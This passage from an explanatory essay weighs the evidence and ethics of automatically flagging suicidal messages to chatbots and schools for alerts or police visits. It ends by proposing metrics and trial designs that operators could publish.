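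There is much less evidence about deaths. *Brief interventions in suicide prevention across the continuum of care* describes a review of four trials of short interventions, in which only one trial found significantly fewer suicides. In an older study, Motto and Bostrom sent caring letters to patients who had refused or dropped out of treatment after leaving a psychiatric hospital. There were significantly fewer suicides among those who got the letters, according to *Development and Implementation of Postdischarge Text Messages to Adolescents With Suicidal Thoughts*. That result is especially relevant because people who confide only in a chatbot may also be avoiding treatment.

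These trials support phone calls, safety plans and kind messages from trained people. They didn't test a one-line alert to a relative, which might lead to a helpful conversation or a 911 call. A company could bring its alerts closer to what the trials tested by helping users write a safety plan and, with their consent, sharing it with their contact in advance.

Mild help can be worth offering even if most flags are wrong, as the earlier cost-effectiveness figures for phone calls and therapy suggest. Ross and colleagues based those figures on the assumption that the calls cut suicide attempts by 17% and the therapy by 53%. They counted money and patients' time, but not distress or loss of liberty for people flagged by mistake. That omission hardly matters for a phone call, but it makes the figures unsuitable for judging police visits.

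### Whether flagging itself saves lives

No published study appears to have shown that automatic message scanning reduces suicides. Vendors' counts of lives saved can't show it, because vendors don't know who would have died without the software. Even for models based on medical records, *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* reported no known prospective study of their effect on patients as of March 2024.

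One reason is that a trial would have to be very large. Ross and colleagues projected that a model that flags 25% of the people at risk, and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, could lower the suicide rate from 15.3 to about 14.8 per 100,000 people a year if each flag led to follow-up calls. A standard calculation suggests that a trial would need almost 90 million people in each group to detect that reduction reliably within a year. Even if flagging prevented a fifth of all suicides, the trial would need about 2.4 million people in each group.

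The operator of a chatbot with a billion users could in principle run such a trial, but it usually doesn't know which users die. A more realistic study would measure suicide attempts, which are much more common, and follow only people whose scores are close to the threshold.

### Three views about using force

Some people think that saving a life outweighs a few days of liberty. The best argument for this is that death is permanent and suicidal crises often pass. Emanuel and colleagues cite evidence that most people who attempt suicide think about the attempt only very briefly beforehand, so a short delay could save decades of life. If saving one person adds forty years of life, then on that comparison alone it would justify holding nearly 3,000 people for five days each.

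But this argument works only if the hold saves the life. If holds in doubtful cases don't reduce deaths, someone who cares only about saving lives has no reason to support them. The comparison also leaves out lost jobs, debts and fear of seeking help. And nearly all the people held lose five days for somebody else's benefit.

Another view is that the state should detain someone only when danger is nearly certain. On this view, a hospital may not detain 100 people to save the one who would otherwise die, just as a court may not jail 100 suspects because one of them is guilty. Maya has committed no crime, and she can't prove she would have been safe. In 2017 the UN's special rapporteur on the right to health, Dainius Pūras, wrote that beliefs about dangerousness are "often based on inappropriate prejudice rather than evidence". He called for the eventual elimination of treatment without consent.

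Nobody can predict suicide with anything close to certainty. In Ross and colleagues' model, even the 1% of people at highest risk have only about a 15% chance of attempting suicide in a given year. A rule that required 95% certainty would prevent almost every hold, including many for people who had just been stopped during an attempt. Under the threshold formula, such a rule would be justified only if a needless hold did 19 times as much harm as a necessary one does good.

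Someone who sees liberty as a right may reject the formula altogether, and no measurement can settle that disagreement. A reasonable compromise is to require strong evidence, such as a recent attempt, and to have a second physician review the decision quickly.

The third view is that forced intervention causes deaths because people stop confiding once they expect the police. The argument is strong because a policy affects many more people than those whose messages are flagged. Suppose police visits save ten lives a year, and the policy is known to a million users who sometimes write about suicide and whose suicide rate is 100 per 100,000 per year. If 5% of them stop confiding, that is 50,000 people, about 50 of whom would otherwise die by suicide each year. If stopping raises their risk by a fifth, ten more die, which cancels out the ten lives saved.

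These numbers are invented, and the real effect could be larger or close to zero. Interviews with young people after a hold suggest that many become more guarded, but nobody has shown how many deaths follow. Emanuel and colleagues say their study doesn't cover how hospitalization policy affects trust among people who might need care.

Confiding in a chatbot may not protect people much. The mother of the 29-year-old woman in NPR's story believes that ChatGPT kept her daughter from opening up to others. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. In a case like hers, keeping the conversation private also kept away people who might have helped. This is a good reason to involve another person early, preferably someone the user has chosen, but a much weaker reason to involve the police.

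### What an operator should measure and publish

Many of these disagreements continue because the organizations that scan messages don't publish what happens next. A school district, chatbot company or crisis line that wanted to show its policy did more good than harm would have to report:

- **Each step.** How many people it scanned, flagged, reviewed and escalated, with separate totals for contacts, parents, crisis services and police, and for suicide and violence.
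- **Errors in both directions.** How often clinicians disagree with the software in a random sample of flagged *and* unflagged conversations. Without the unflagged ones, nobody can estimate how many people the software misses.
- **What responders found.** How many people were safe, in distress or already hurt, and how many visits involved handcuffs, force, a hospital examination or a hold.
- **What happened later.** Suicide attempts, deaths and further holds after three and 12 months. Independent researchers could link the records without giving the company anyone's medical history.
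- **Costs to the person.** Bills, lost work, housing problems and whether they would ask for help again, from a survey that includes people flagged by mistake.
- **Silence.** Whether people write less about suicide after an alert or after the operator announces a stricter policy, and whether they talk to someone else instead.
- **Differences between groups.** All of these results by age, race, language and disability, where the operator can collect that information lawfully.
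- **The threshold and the reasons for it.** The values of *B* and *H* behind each response, so that others can recalculate the result with their own.

With those values, an operator could also report a policy's *net benefit*:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t / (1 − t)

Here *n* is the number of people assessed and *t* is the threshold. If police visit all 1,000 flagged people, 30 of whom are in danger, the net benefit is about −0.045. Even after counting the 30 people in danger who get a visit, the policy does as much harm overall as failing to help 45 people in danger.

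Researchers could test whether the response helps by comparing people whose scores fall just above the threshold with people just below it. The two groups are nearly alike, but only those above the threshold get the response. If they later make fewer suicide attempts, the response probably helped. Comparing all flagged people with everyone else would be misleading, because flagged people are in more danger to begin with.

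An operator could also introduce a new response in some regions before others, or randomly assign people to one of two reasonable responses. For example, among flagged users with a trusted contact, half could get a call from a counselor before the operator alerts anyone, and the other half could have their contact alerted immediately. Both groups would get help, and within a year or two the operator might know whether calling the user first prevents needless police visits without leading to more suicide attempts.
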